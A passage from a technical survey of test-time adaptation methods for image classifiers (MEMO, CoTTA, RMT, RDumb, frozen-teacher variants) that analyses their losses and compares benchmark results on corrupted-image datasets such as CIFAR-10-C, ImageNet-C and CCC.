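Rotation training and TTT++ require the auxiliary task during the original training, so they can't adapt a classifier that was trained without it. CTA can start from an already trained classifier but still needs the training data, for 50 epochs of contrastive training and another 50 of alignment. These methods may not be worth the effort. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling, which work on almost any classifier, outperform test-time training with an auxiliary task. Jung and colleagues got 20.0% error on CIFAR-10-C with online rotation training and 17.3% with Tent, both on a ResNet-26 but with different normalisation layers.

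Waiting for other images delays adaptation. A camera that sends one image per second takes over two minutes to fill CTA's batch of 128. The system can classify new images with its old weights in the meantime, but it reacts late if the weather changes. A queue of stored features lets statistics matching use smaller batches, but it takes up memory, and the stored features were computed with slightly outdated weights.

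The biggest drawback can be the amount of computation. Sun and colleagues estimate that the time their method takes, relative to ordinary classification, is twice the number of copies times the number of steps. With 32 copies and ten steps, it would take 640 times as long. By the same estimate, CTA takes about 80 times as long, with two views and 20 rounds. Sun and colleagues suggest adapting only when the rotation loss is high. In their experiments, this would have skipped about 80% of the images, and the remaining 20% contained most of the errors, but they did not test the shortcut thoroughly.

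Repeated passes over the test data are impossible if each image must be classified as it arrives. When Chen and colleagues ran AdaContrast for a single pass over VisDA-C instead of 15, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 78.7%.

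## MEMO: adapting to a single image

Zhang and colleagues designed MEMO (marginal entropy minimization with one test point) for ordinary trained classifiers and for images that arrive one at a time. It doesn't need the other images that a contrastive loss pushes away, or the special training that most of the contrastive methods require.

### The algorithm

For each test image, MEMO does the following:

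1. It makes $B$ views with AugMix, which passes the image through random chains of simple operations (rotating, shearing, reducing the number of colours and so on) and blends the results.
2. It runs the classifier on every view and averages the class probabilities, $\bar p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i p_i$. This average is the "marginal" prediction in the method's name.
3. It takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of $\bar p$, updating all the weights.
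4. It classifies the original image with the new weights.
5. It restores the source weights.

The first two steps are plain view averaging. MEMO adds the gradient step, then predicts from the original image instead of using the average.

With several views, the gradient step can change the model's answer as well as make it more confident. If the model predicts "cat" by a narrow margin on the original image but "dog" on most of the views, lowering the entropy of the averaged prediction pushes the model towards "dog".

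Zhang and colleagues used 32 views for CIFAR images and 64 for most ImageNet models. They chose the learning rate and the number of steps on the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. AugMix leaves out operations that resemble the fifteen test corruptions, so the views don't simply reproduce them. If the network has batch normalisation, MEMO by default also mixes the stored statistics with those of the single test image, following Schneider and colleagues. This single-image normalisation accounts for a good part of MEMO's results.

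### What the loss rewards

The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\log\bar p_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \text{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first equality follows from writing $\bar p_k$ as an average over views, and the second from the fact that cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence. MEMO's loss is therefore low only when the model's predictions are confident and agree across views. The first term is the mean entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model is confident on each view. The second term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the predictions are from their average and is zero only when they are all the same.

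Three pairs of views with two classes show how the parts combine:

| Views | Average | Entropy of average | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Mean entropy alone gives the first and third pairs the same score, although the predictions in the first pair contradict each other. MEMO's loss gives those two pairs different scores, but it gives the first and second pairs the same score because it depends only on the average prediction across views.

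The loss can therefore fall while one of its parts gets worse. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, construct an example with three views and four classes. One gradient step lowers the loss from 1.0714 to 1.0699. The mean entropy falls by 0.0019, but the disagreement rises by 0.0004. They acknowledge that driving the loss to zero would force both parts to zero, but one small step leaves the loss far from zero.

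They also derive how the loss pushes on each view's class scores, the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. With two classes, the push on view $i$'s score for the first class is

$$\frac{1}{B}\,p_{i1}\,p_{i2}\,\log\frac{\bar p_1}{\bar p_2}$$

and the push on the second class is equal and opposite. For the views (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) the average is tied, so the logarithm is zero and the loss gives no direction at all, even though the disagreement is large. If the second view is (0.2, 0.8) instead, the average is (0.55, 0.45). The first view then gets a push of 0.009 and the second a push of 0.016, both towards the first class. A slim lead in the average thus sets the direction for every view, whether or not the leading class is correct. A view with all its probability on one class gets no push. (The views share one set of weights, so the scores may not actually move as these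 pushes suggest.)

### Results on ImageNet-C

The table gives mCE (lower is better) for three of the source models that Zhang and colleagues tested: a plain ResNet-50, the ResNet-50 trained with heavier augmentation, and RVT-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, heavier augmentation | RVT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 76.7 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
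| View averaging | 77.9 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| Single-image normalisation | 71.4 | 51.3 | 48.0 |
| Tent on one image, with reset | 70.4 | 50.7 | 47.9 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 49.8 | 40.6 |
| New statistics, batches of 256 | 61.6 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| Tent without reset, batches of 64 | 54.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 |

On the plain ResNet-50, MEMO lowers mCE by 6.8 points, of which 5.3 come from single-image normalisation and 1.5 from the gradient step. Tent, run on one image with the same normalisation, reaches 70.4, so it gets most of those 1.5 points without augmented views. MEMO's remaining half-point advantage may not come entirely from its views, because MEMO trains all the parameters while Tent trains only the normalisation layers' scales and shifts.

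RVT-small behaves quite differently. Normalisation gains 1.4 points and Tent on one image adds another 0.1, while MEMO gains 8.8 in total. The remaining 7.3 points must come from the views, training all the weights, or both. Zhang and colleagues also switched from plain gradient descent to AdamW for this network, and the published comparisons don't separate these factors.

How much a batch helps also depends on the network. On the ResNets, methods that see many images with the same corruption beat MEMO by a wide margin, as expected, since a batch provides much more information about the corruption. On RVT-small, MEMO beats all of them, including a version of Tent that trains every weight and reaches 44.7.

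### Adaptation compared with view averaging

MEMO already computes predictions for the augmented views, so one could instead average them and leave the network unadapted. On ImageNet-C, this performs worse than a single prediction on the unaugmented image for every network in the table, presumably because AugMix further degrades images that are already corrupted. Unfamiliarity with AugMix can't be the whole explanation, since the ResNet-50 with heavier augmentation was trained on AugMix images and still loses 1.6 points.

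MEMO adapts the model on these views but predicts from the original image, which may be why it improves accuracy where averaging predictions over the views reduces it. But the ResNet comparison overstates the benefit of the gradient step, because MEMO includes single-image normalisation and the view-averaging baseline does not. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for view averaging with this normalisation.

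The CIFAR-10-C experiment is fairer in this respect. Its ResNet-26 uses group normalisation, so neither method changes any stored statistics. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, the error is 22.5% without adaptation, 19.9% with view averaging and 19.6% with MEMO. View averaging therefore gives about 90% of MEMO's improvement without a gradient step.

The gradient step matters more as the corruption gets more severe. On clean CIFAR-10 images, both methods reduce the error from 9.2% to 7.3%. MEMO's error is lower by 0.1 points at severity 1 (12.1% against 12.2%) and by 0.7 points at severity 5 (29.7% against 30.4%). At severity 5, the results differ a good deal between individual corruptions.

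| Corruption | Unadapted | View averaging | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.4 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| Impulse noise | 50.3 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| Defocus blur | 24.1 | 28.3 | 26.4 |
| Motion blur | 24.5 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Zoom blur | 24.1 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Fog | 28.0 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| Contrast | 29.7 | 32.9 | 28.3 |
| JPEG compression | 28.3 | 21.7 | 21.7 |

Averaging is slightly better than MEMO on noise. MEMO's advantage comes largely from blur and contrast, where averaging lowers accuracy and MEMO lowers it less or not at all. Zhang and colleagues write that MEMO improves on the baselines across all corruption types, but in their results it is worse than the unadapted network on three kinds of blur at this severity.

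On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, whether MEMO beats view averaging depends on the model. View averaging lowers RVT-small's error from 73.9% to 68.9%, slightly better than MEMO's 69.8%. On a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on billions of Instagram images, averaging lowers the error from 54.9% to 49.1%, and MEMO lowers it to 43.2%. The images in ImageNet-A share no common corruption that could be estimated from a batch, and methods that adapt to a batch mostly gave no benefit or increased the error.

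Sukumar and Thayasiyam applied MEMO's gradient step to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text, and measured the accuracy of the views' averaged prediction before and after. Accuracy didn't improve in any of 54 configurations, which covered two groups of parameters and nine learning rates. MEMO's final prediction isn't this average, so the result doesn't refute the gains in the table. But it suggests that the step adds little to the information already in the views, and that any benefit comes from transferring their averaged prediction to the original image.

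### How much agreement contributes

To find out which part of MEMO's loss reduces error, Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss with two alternatives. One was the mean entropy of the predictions for each view, which rewards only confidence. The other was the average cross-entropy between all pairs of views, which they intended to test agreement alone. On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO had an error of 19.6% and both alternatives had 20.0%.

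They conclude that both signals are important, but the evidence is thin. All three losses lower the error by 2.5 to 2.9 points, so either alternative gives most of the benefit, and the paper reports no error bars. The alternatives also ran with the hyperparameters chosen for MEMO, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage.

The test of agreement has a further problem. Cross-entropy between two views includes the entropy of the first, so minimising it also favours confident predictions. Two views with identical predictions of (0.5, 0.5) have a cross-entropy of 0.693, and two with identical predictions of (0.9, 0.1) have 0.325, although both pairs agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues say that their loss can't easily be split into its two signals, which is why they used substitutes. The identity above does split it, and minimising the KL term alone would have tested agreement directly.

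Comparing MEMO's loss with mean entropy is a sound test of the disagreement term, because the two losses differ only by that term. Adding it lowers CIFAR-10-C error by 0.4 points and RVT-small's mCE by 0.6 (from 41.2 to 40.6). It makes no difference on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set without artificial corruption, and raises ImageNet-A error by 0.1 points. Agreement between views therefore seems to make a real but small contribution to MEMO. Most of the gradient step's benefit comes from making the model more confident on altered copies.

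The choice of views matters about as much. Replacing AugMix with random crops and flips raised the error on CIFAR-10-C by 0.6 points, to 20.2%. It lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 by 0.1 points, so stronger augmentations seem to help mainly when the images are corrupted.

### Cost and the need to reset

Zhang and colleagues measured the time per image for a ResNet-50 on one graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per image |
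|---|---|
| Single-image normalisation | 0.025 |
| View averaging, 4 views | 0.063 |
| MEMO, 4 views | 0.104 |
| View averaging, 64 views | 0.774 |
| MEMO, 64 views | 0.975 |

Normalisation alone thus gives 5.3 of MEMO's 6.8 points in about a fortieth of the time. With 64 views per image, one pass over the 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C would take about six weeks. Most of the time is spent making the altered copies, which the implementation made one after another, so making them in parallel should help considerably. Using fewer views also saves time, and four or eight already gave a substantial gain on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

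Another way to save time would be to adapt only on uncertain images. Zhang and colleagues tried taking the gradient step only when the entropy of the average prediction exceeded half its maximum, and accuracy on the corruptions used for tuning fell slightly. This wouldn't have saved much time anyway, since computing the entropy requires all the views.

Because MEMO resets its weights after each image, it can't build on what it learned from earlier ones. After a thousand foggy images, it starts on the next with the same weights as on the first. Without the reset, however, MEMO tended to collapse to predicting the same label for every image. Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible remedies: training only the normalisation layers, or penalising large departures from the source weights.

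### MEMO in later comparisons

The reset also makes MEMO very stable, which shows on long streams. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated the fifteen corruptions twenty times at severity 5. MEMO adapted to one image at a time and reset after each, while the other adaptation methods in the table worked on batches. EATA is a variant of Tent that skips unreliable images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

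| Method | Batch size | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | – | 56.5 | 18.0 |
| MEMO | 1 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| New statistics | 10 | 75.1 | 26.9 |
| Tent | 10 | 39.0 | 4.7 |
| EATA | 10 | 73.6 | 36.4 |
| New statistics | 64 | 79.1 | 31.4 |
| Tent | 64 | 20.1 | 11.1 |
| EATA | 64 | 61.6 | 43.3 |

MEMO improves on the source model on both datasets, whereas Tent ends up far below it. But recomputing the statistics on ten images is more accurate than MEMO, involves no learning and, like MEMO, can't accumulate errors. A system that can wait for ten images with similar corruption has little reason to use MEMO on these networks. MEMO can also reduce accuracy, as it did from 54.7% to 53.2% on DomainNet-126, where a model trained on photographs must classify paintings, sketches and clip art.

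Sójka and colleagues could not finish their longest test with MEMO, a stream of 7.5 million images with changing corruptions, which they estimated would take 972 hours on one graphics card. MEMO's accuracy was 19.3% over the first 623,000 images, while the source model's was 16.8% over the full stream.

A comparison restricted to single images suits MEMO better. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests ten methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, resetting each method after every image. The model is ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer without batch normalisation, so MEMO's result does not come from recomputing batch-normalisation statistics. MEMO came third, with 56.3% accuracy against 55.0% for the unadapted model.

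That average combines very uneven results. MEMO raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.0% to 69.6%, but lowered it from 62.4% to 42.6% on snow and from 62.7% to 47.8% on frost. Without the contrast images, MEMO would average 55.4%, and the unadapted model 56.7%. None of the other nine methods exceeded 38% on contrast. MEMO may have done so well there because AugMix includes operations that stretch an image's contrast and so partly undo this corruption, although averaging over AugMix views gave worse results on contrast in CIFAR-10-C. Luo and colleagues suggest that updating the full model from a single unlabelled image can be unstable, which would fit the drops in accuracy on snow and frost.

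ELaTTA, the comparison paper's own method, did best, with 57.8%. It uses no augmented views and does not change the model's weights. Before deployment, it finds the 16 directions in which the features of training images vary most. For each test image, it then tries 96 small corrections along those directions and keeps the one that gives the lowest entropy. Unlike MEMO, it needs training images beforehand, but MEMO needs about 65 times as much computation per image.

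## CoTTA: a slow teacher on a continual stream

MEMO discards what it learns from each image, whereas CoTTA (continual test-time adaptation) never resets the whole model, so later images can benefit from earlier ones. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* for systems such as self-driving cars, which operate in changing conditions. Clouds may turn to rain, or the car may leave a tunnel and the picture is suddenly too bright.

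### How errors accumulate

Carrying updates over from one corruption to the next can help. When Guha Majumdar and Saha tested Tent on Gaussian noise a second time, after 160 batches of other corruptions, its accuracy on the noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4%.

Because the model trains on its own predictions, its errors can compound. If it mistakes a noisy image of a dog for a cat, the update makes it more likely to predict "cat" for similar images in the next batch, and those predictions become more wrong targets. Wang and colleagues also identify forgetting as a danger. The longer the model adapts, the less it retains of what it learned from labelled images, so after a hard corruption it may not recover even when the images become easy again.

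Tent deteriorates badly on a continual stream of CIFAR-100-C. Its error rises from 37.2% on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, to 90.4% on the fifteenth, JPEG compression. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone gives 42.1% and 41.2% on the same two corruptions, so the last is no harder than the first and the damage comes from Tent's adaptation.

### The algorithm

CoTTA keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which both start with the source weights. For each batch it does the following:

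1. The teacher predicts class probabilities $q$ for each image. If the source model's confidence on the image is below a threshold, CoTTA replaces $q$ with the teacher's average prediction over 32 randomly altered views.
2. The student predicts probabilities $p$ for the original image and takes one gradient step on the cross-entropy $-\sum_c q_c\log p_c$, updating all its weights.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
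4. Each of the student's weights returns to its source value with a small probability.

The teacher's prediction on the original image is the system's answer. No gradient flows into the teacher.

Step 1 uses the source model's confidence as a rough measure of how far an image is from the training data. Wang and colleagues included this check because altered views sometimes reduced accuracy on images the source model was already confident about. The alterations include colour changes, shifts, flips, blur and Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is also one of the fifteen test corruptions, whereas MEMO's AugMix leaves out operations that resemble the test corruptions.

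Step 4, random restoration, resets each of the student's weights to its source value with a probability that Wang and colleagues set to 0.01 per batch. Each CIFAR corruption has 50 batches of 200 images, so about 40% of the weights are reset at least once per corruption ($1-0.99^{50}\approx0.395$).

### The half-life of the source weights

In step 3, the teacher's weights $\theta'$ follow a moving average of the student's weights $\theta$:

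$$\theta'_{n} = \alpha\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{n}$$

Sójka and colleagues give 0.999 as the usual value of $\alpha$, so each step closes a thousandth of the gap between teacher and student. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

$$\theta'_n = \alpha^n\theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{n-i}\theta_i$$

The first term is the contribution of the source weights $\theta_0$. It has halved when $0.999^n = 0.5$, which means

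$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.999} \approx \frac{-0.6931}{-0.0010005} \approx 693$$

One pass through CIFAR-10-C takes 750 batches of 200, after which the source weights still make up $0.999^{750}\approx47\%$ of the average. After ten passes, their share is about 0.06%, not counting source weights that random restoration puts back through the student. The standard benchmark therefore ends when the teacher is still about half source model, so it provides little evidence about how a teacher made up entirely of adapted weights performs.

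### The original results

Wang and colleagues added CoTTA's parts one at a time on a continual stream of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The table gives errors in per cent, with averages for the first three corruptions, which are all noise, and for the last ten.

| Method | First three | Last ten | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 70.3 | 34.1 | 43.5 |
| New statistics | 30.2 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
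| Tent | 24.7 | 19.1 | 20.7 |
| Teacher only | 26.9 | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| Teacher and view averaging | 23.8 | 14.9 | 17.4 |
| Full CoTTA, with restoration | 24.1 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

View averaging helps mostly on noise corruptions, perhaps because the views themselves contain noise. Random restoration has no effect on the error for the first three corruptions but lowers it by 1.8 points on the last ten, as expected if it counteracts forgetting.

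On CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA's error was 32.5%, against 35.4% with new statistics and 60.9% with Tent. On ImageNet-C, averaged over ten orders of the corruptions, its error was 63.0%, against 66.5% for Tent and 82.4% without adaptation. The advantage over Tent on ImageNet-C did not hold in the robust mean teacher paper's later comparison on the standard order, where CoTTA had an error of 62.7% and Tent 62.6%.

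The longest test in the original paper used a different task, labelling every pixel of street scenes. Wang and colleagues ran the methods on images of fog, night, rain and snow, repeating the cycle ten times for 16,000 images in all. CoTTA's score on fog was 70.9 in the first round and 70.8 in the tenth, while Tent's fell from 69.0 to 61.8. This looked like good evidence that a slow teacher with random restoration could run indefinitely.

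### RMT: adding feature alignment

CoTTA matches only the student's and teacher's predictions. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (Döbler, Marsden and Yang, 2022) introduced RMT, which keeps the slow teacher but drops random restoration, adds a loss on features and changes the prediction loss.

Cross-entropy gives the student no gradient when it agrees exactly with the teacher, even if both are only 60% sure. RMT therefore uses symmetric cross-entropy, which adds the same loss with the two distributions swapped:

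$$L_{\text{SCE}} = -\sum_c q_c\log p_c - \sum_c p_c\log q_c$$

With two classes, the second sum adds $\log(1/q-1)$ to the derivative with respect to $p$, where $p$ and $q$ are now the student's and teacher's probabilities for the same class. The derivative of the full loss is $-0.41$ at $p=q=0.6$ and $-2.20$ at $p=q=0.9$. A gradient step therefore raises the student's confidence, and raises it more when the teacher is more confident. This helps if the teacher is right, but it also reinforces confident mistakes.

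For the feature loss, RMT stores the average source features of each class as prototypes before deployment. At test time it finds the prototype most similar to each image's features. A contrastive loss then pulls together the features of the image, those of an altered view and this prototype, and pushes them away from the rest of the batch. Because the prototypes never change, they keep the features close to those the classifier was trained on. But if an image's features are closest to the wrong prototype, the loss pulls them towards the wrong class.

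Döbler and colleagues measured what each part contributes. The figures are errors in per cent on continual streams at severity 5.

| Configuration | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow teacher, cross-entropy | 18.8 | 32.1 | 65.9 |
| Slow teacher, symmetric cross-entropy | 17.9 | 31.5 | 62.8 |
| + loss on an altered view | 18.0 | 31.2 | 61.9 |
| + combined student and teacher outputs | 17.1 | 30.5 | 60.1 |
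| + contrastive feature alignment | 16.7 | 30.1 | 59.9 |
| + warm-up on source images | 14.5 | 29.0 | 59.8 |
| + labelled source images during adaptation | 13.9 | 27.6 | 57.9 |

Feature alignment lowers the error by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on corrupted images, but by 1.8 points on DomainNet-126, where the style of the pictures changes. On CIFAR-10-C the warm-up matters most. It trains the student and teacher on 50,000 source images before deployment. Without it, RMT's error is 16.7%, slightly worse than CoTTA's 16.2%. Döbler and colleagues call the version with warm-up source-free, although it is source-free only after deployment.

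They also found that slow teachers do much better when the difficulty rises gradually. When the severity of each corruption climbed from 1 to 5 and back, CoTTA's error on the severity-5 images of ImageNet-C fell from 62.7% to 43.1%. That stream has nine times as many images, so some of the gain may come from longer training. A second experiment avoided this problem by reordering the standard stream. A slow teacher with symmetric cross-entropy had an error of 51.5% when the corruptions went from easy to hard and 63.5% in the reverse order, a far bigger difference than any single part of RMT made.

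### CCC and RDumb

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, asked what happens after the standard stream ends. They built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as a stream of all 50,000 images for each ImageNet-C corruption.

CCC applies two corruptions to every image. One fades in steps of a quarter of a severity level while the other grows, until only the second is left and a third begins to appear. To stop some stretches from being much harder than others, Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on each combination, using 463 million corrupted images, and chose paths along which it stays roughly constant. CCC has three difficulty levels, with target accuracies of 34%, 17% and 2%. Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds of change and three corruption orders.

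They proposed a simple alternative, RDumb, which trains as Tent does but skips images with uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones. It restores the source weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. ETA is the same method without resets, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50.

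| Method | ImageNet-C stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA beats new statistics by 2.5 points on the shorter stream, but on CCC it does worse than the unadapted model at every difficulty. Its teacher and random restoration delay the decline but don't stop it. ETA comes second on the shorter stream but ends up near chance on CCC-Medium. Only EATA and RDumb stay above new statistics throughout. With a vision transformer, however, EATA's accuracy on CCC-Medium is 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with RDumb.

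Resets lower accuracy so little because adaptation is fast. On the corruptions used for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset every 1,000 batches keeps most of the period of high accuracy. The exact interval hardly matters, since accuracy in the tuning experiment was 46.0% with resets every 500 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. Even RDumb can lower accuracy, though, as it did from 9.3% to 8.0% with a small Swin transformer on CCC-Hard.

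Press and colleagues also built a small model of the decline, in which two classes differ along one direction and the corruption adds noise mostly at right angles to it. Minimising entropy first gives more weight to the useful direction, and accuracy rises. If the noise is strong enough, further training gives weight to the noisy direction, because large noise values also produce confident predictions. Accuracy then falls while entropy keeps falling. The weights grow both in this model and in a ResNet-50, but in the ResNet-50 the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so the size of the weights is a poor warning sign.

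Collapse may not show up in tests on CIFAR-10-C. Press and colleagues ran Tent on it for 100 million images without a collapse, but Sójka and colleagues later got an average accuracy of only 20.1% over 3 million, so the settings evidently matter as much as the length of the run.

Later methods try to improve on fixed resets. *RDumb++* (2026) is a drift-aware variant tested on CCC-Medium streams of one million images. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also evaluates its reset scheme on CCC.

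### A teacher that never changes

Sójka and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for CoTTA and similar methods. They set $\alpha=1$, so the teacher keeps its source weights throughout, and take the final predictions from the student. They call this an intransigent teacher. The teacher must still recompute its normalisation statistics on the test images. With the stored source statistics, CoTTA's accuracy on twenty passes of ImageNet-C is 17.6%, no better than the source model's 18.0%.

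As the source term in the moving-average formula vanishes, the teacher becomes an average of past students, including their errors. It then produces worse targets, which lead to worse students. A frozen teacher also makes errors, but training the student cannot add to them.

The first experiment tests CoTTA's prediction consistency loss and AdaContrast's contrastive loss, each without the rest of its method. The contrastive loss aligns features and leaves the final classification layer unchanged. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50. CCC here means one CCC-Medium run.

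| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, twenty passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction consistency | Moving average | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Prediction consistency | Frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Feature alignment | Moving average | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Feature alignment | Frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

Freezing the teacher makes almost no difference to feature alignment in one pass but a very large difference on the longer streams. In the paper's main experiments, however, new normalisation statistics alone reach 31.4% over twenty passes and 27.3% on CCC. Prediction consistency with a frozen teacher only matches those figures, so it seems to add nothing beyond the statistics, while feature alignment adds about five points. A student that learns to reproduce a fixed teacher's predictions has little room to surpass it, whereas the contrastive loss also compares different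 images, which provides information that the teacher's predictions don't contain.

The full methods give a less tidy picture. These accuracies are for batches of 64.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, twenty passes | ImageNet-C, twenty passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 56.5 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| New statistics | 79.1 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| RDumb | 81.1 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 | 18.8 | 2.4 |
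| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 26.3 |

Freezing keeps both methods above the source model everywhere, but CoTTA loses 17.4 points on ImageNet-C, where the original version had the best result of any method in the study. On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA with a frozen teacher is almost 11 points worse than new statistics alone. Even when Sójka and colleagues used the labels to choose its learning rate, it reached only 79.2%, the same as with no training.

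To save time, they ran CoTTA with one altered view instead of 32. When they checked with 32 views, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was higher but still declined over repeated passes. Random restoration did not prevent the decline either. Switching it off lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 56.0% to 52.7% on CIFAR-10-C and raised it from 52.8% to 53.5% on ImageNet-C.

On CCC, neither frozen-teacher method beats new statistics, and RDumb leads both by more than ten points. Sójka and colleagues object that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that someone has to choose the reset interval. Both objections are fair, but RDumb's average accuracy already includes the drops, and the tuning experiment suggests that accuracy isn't very sensitive to the interval.

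The case for freezing the teacher is stronger on networks without batch normalisation, which have no batch statistics to update. On a vision transformer, with learning rates tuned on the standard stream, AdaContrast's accuracy over twenty passes of ImageNet-C was 33.9% with a moving teacher and 43.5% with a frozen one, compared with 39.8% for the unadapted model.

### How fast should the teacher move?

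Between a half-life of 693 steps and a frozen teacher there are many intermediate speeds. Sójka and colleagues tested several over twenty passes (accuracy in per cent, with half-lives computed from the rates):

| Rate $\alpha$ | Half-life in steps | AdaContrast, CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | CoTTA, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 79.3 | 14.9 | 5.4 | 23.6 |
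| 0.999 | 693 | 81.9 | 55.9 | 18.8 | 52.8 |
| 0.9995 | 1,386 | 83.2 | 68.6 | 25.6 | 55.1 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 85.8 | 78.3 | 38.6 | 50.9 |
| 1 | None | 85.4 | 68.4 | 40.4 | 35.4 |

In three of the four columns, a very slow teacher beats a frozen one. But when Sójka and colleagues extended a CoTTA run to 100 passes, the teacher with $\alpha=0.9999$ eventually did worse than the frozen one. On short streams, a faster teacher does better. In a single pass of ImageNet-C, Döbler and colleagues got an error of 57.9% from RMT (with labelled source images) at $\alpha=0.999$ and 60.9% at 0.9999. The best rate therefore depends on how long the system will run, which its operator usually doesn't know.

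A compromise is to freeze the teacher after it has learned for a while. Sójka and colleagues froze CoTTA's teacher after the first of twenty passes and got 45.0% on ImageNet-C, recovering more than half of the performance lost by freezing it from the start. For AdaContrast, the same schedule was two points worse than freezing from the start.

*DESA-TTA* (2026) instead varies the rate during the stream and makes the teacher move faster when it is uncertain. Suppose the teacher's weights have expected squared error $V_T$, measured from the unknown best weights, the student's have $V_S$, and the two errors have an expected dot product of $C$. The best share of the old teacher in the new average is then

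$$m^\star = \frac{V_S - C}{V_T + V_S - 2C}$$

If $C=0$ and $V_S=V_T=1$, the best share is 0.5. If the teacher's error rises to 3 while the student's stays at 1, the best share falls to 0.25. The mathematics is sound, but the student learns from the teacher, so its error will probably rise too. If both get worse, moving the teacher faster towards the student may not help. *DESA-TTA* also anchors the model to its source weights, which should limit this risk.

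Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, freeze the whole network, not just the teacher. Their method, GAIN, keeps running estimates of each class's average features and uses them to propose a corrected prediction for each image. It then estimates whether the correction improves on the source model's prediction and applies it fully, partly or not at all. GAIN reaches 61.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C without any gradient steps. Errors can still enter its running estimates but cannot damage the network's weights.

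## TIPI: invariance to the worst small perturbation

MEMO, CoTTA and the contrastive methods alter images at random, using operations that their designers picked in advance. *TIPI* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tang et al., 2023) first tested ordinary augmentations, such as random crops and flips, and found that they helped with some corruptions but not others. TIPI (test-time adaptation with transformation invariance) instead computes, for each image, a tiny pixel change that strongly alters the prediction, and trains the model to ignore it.

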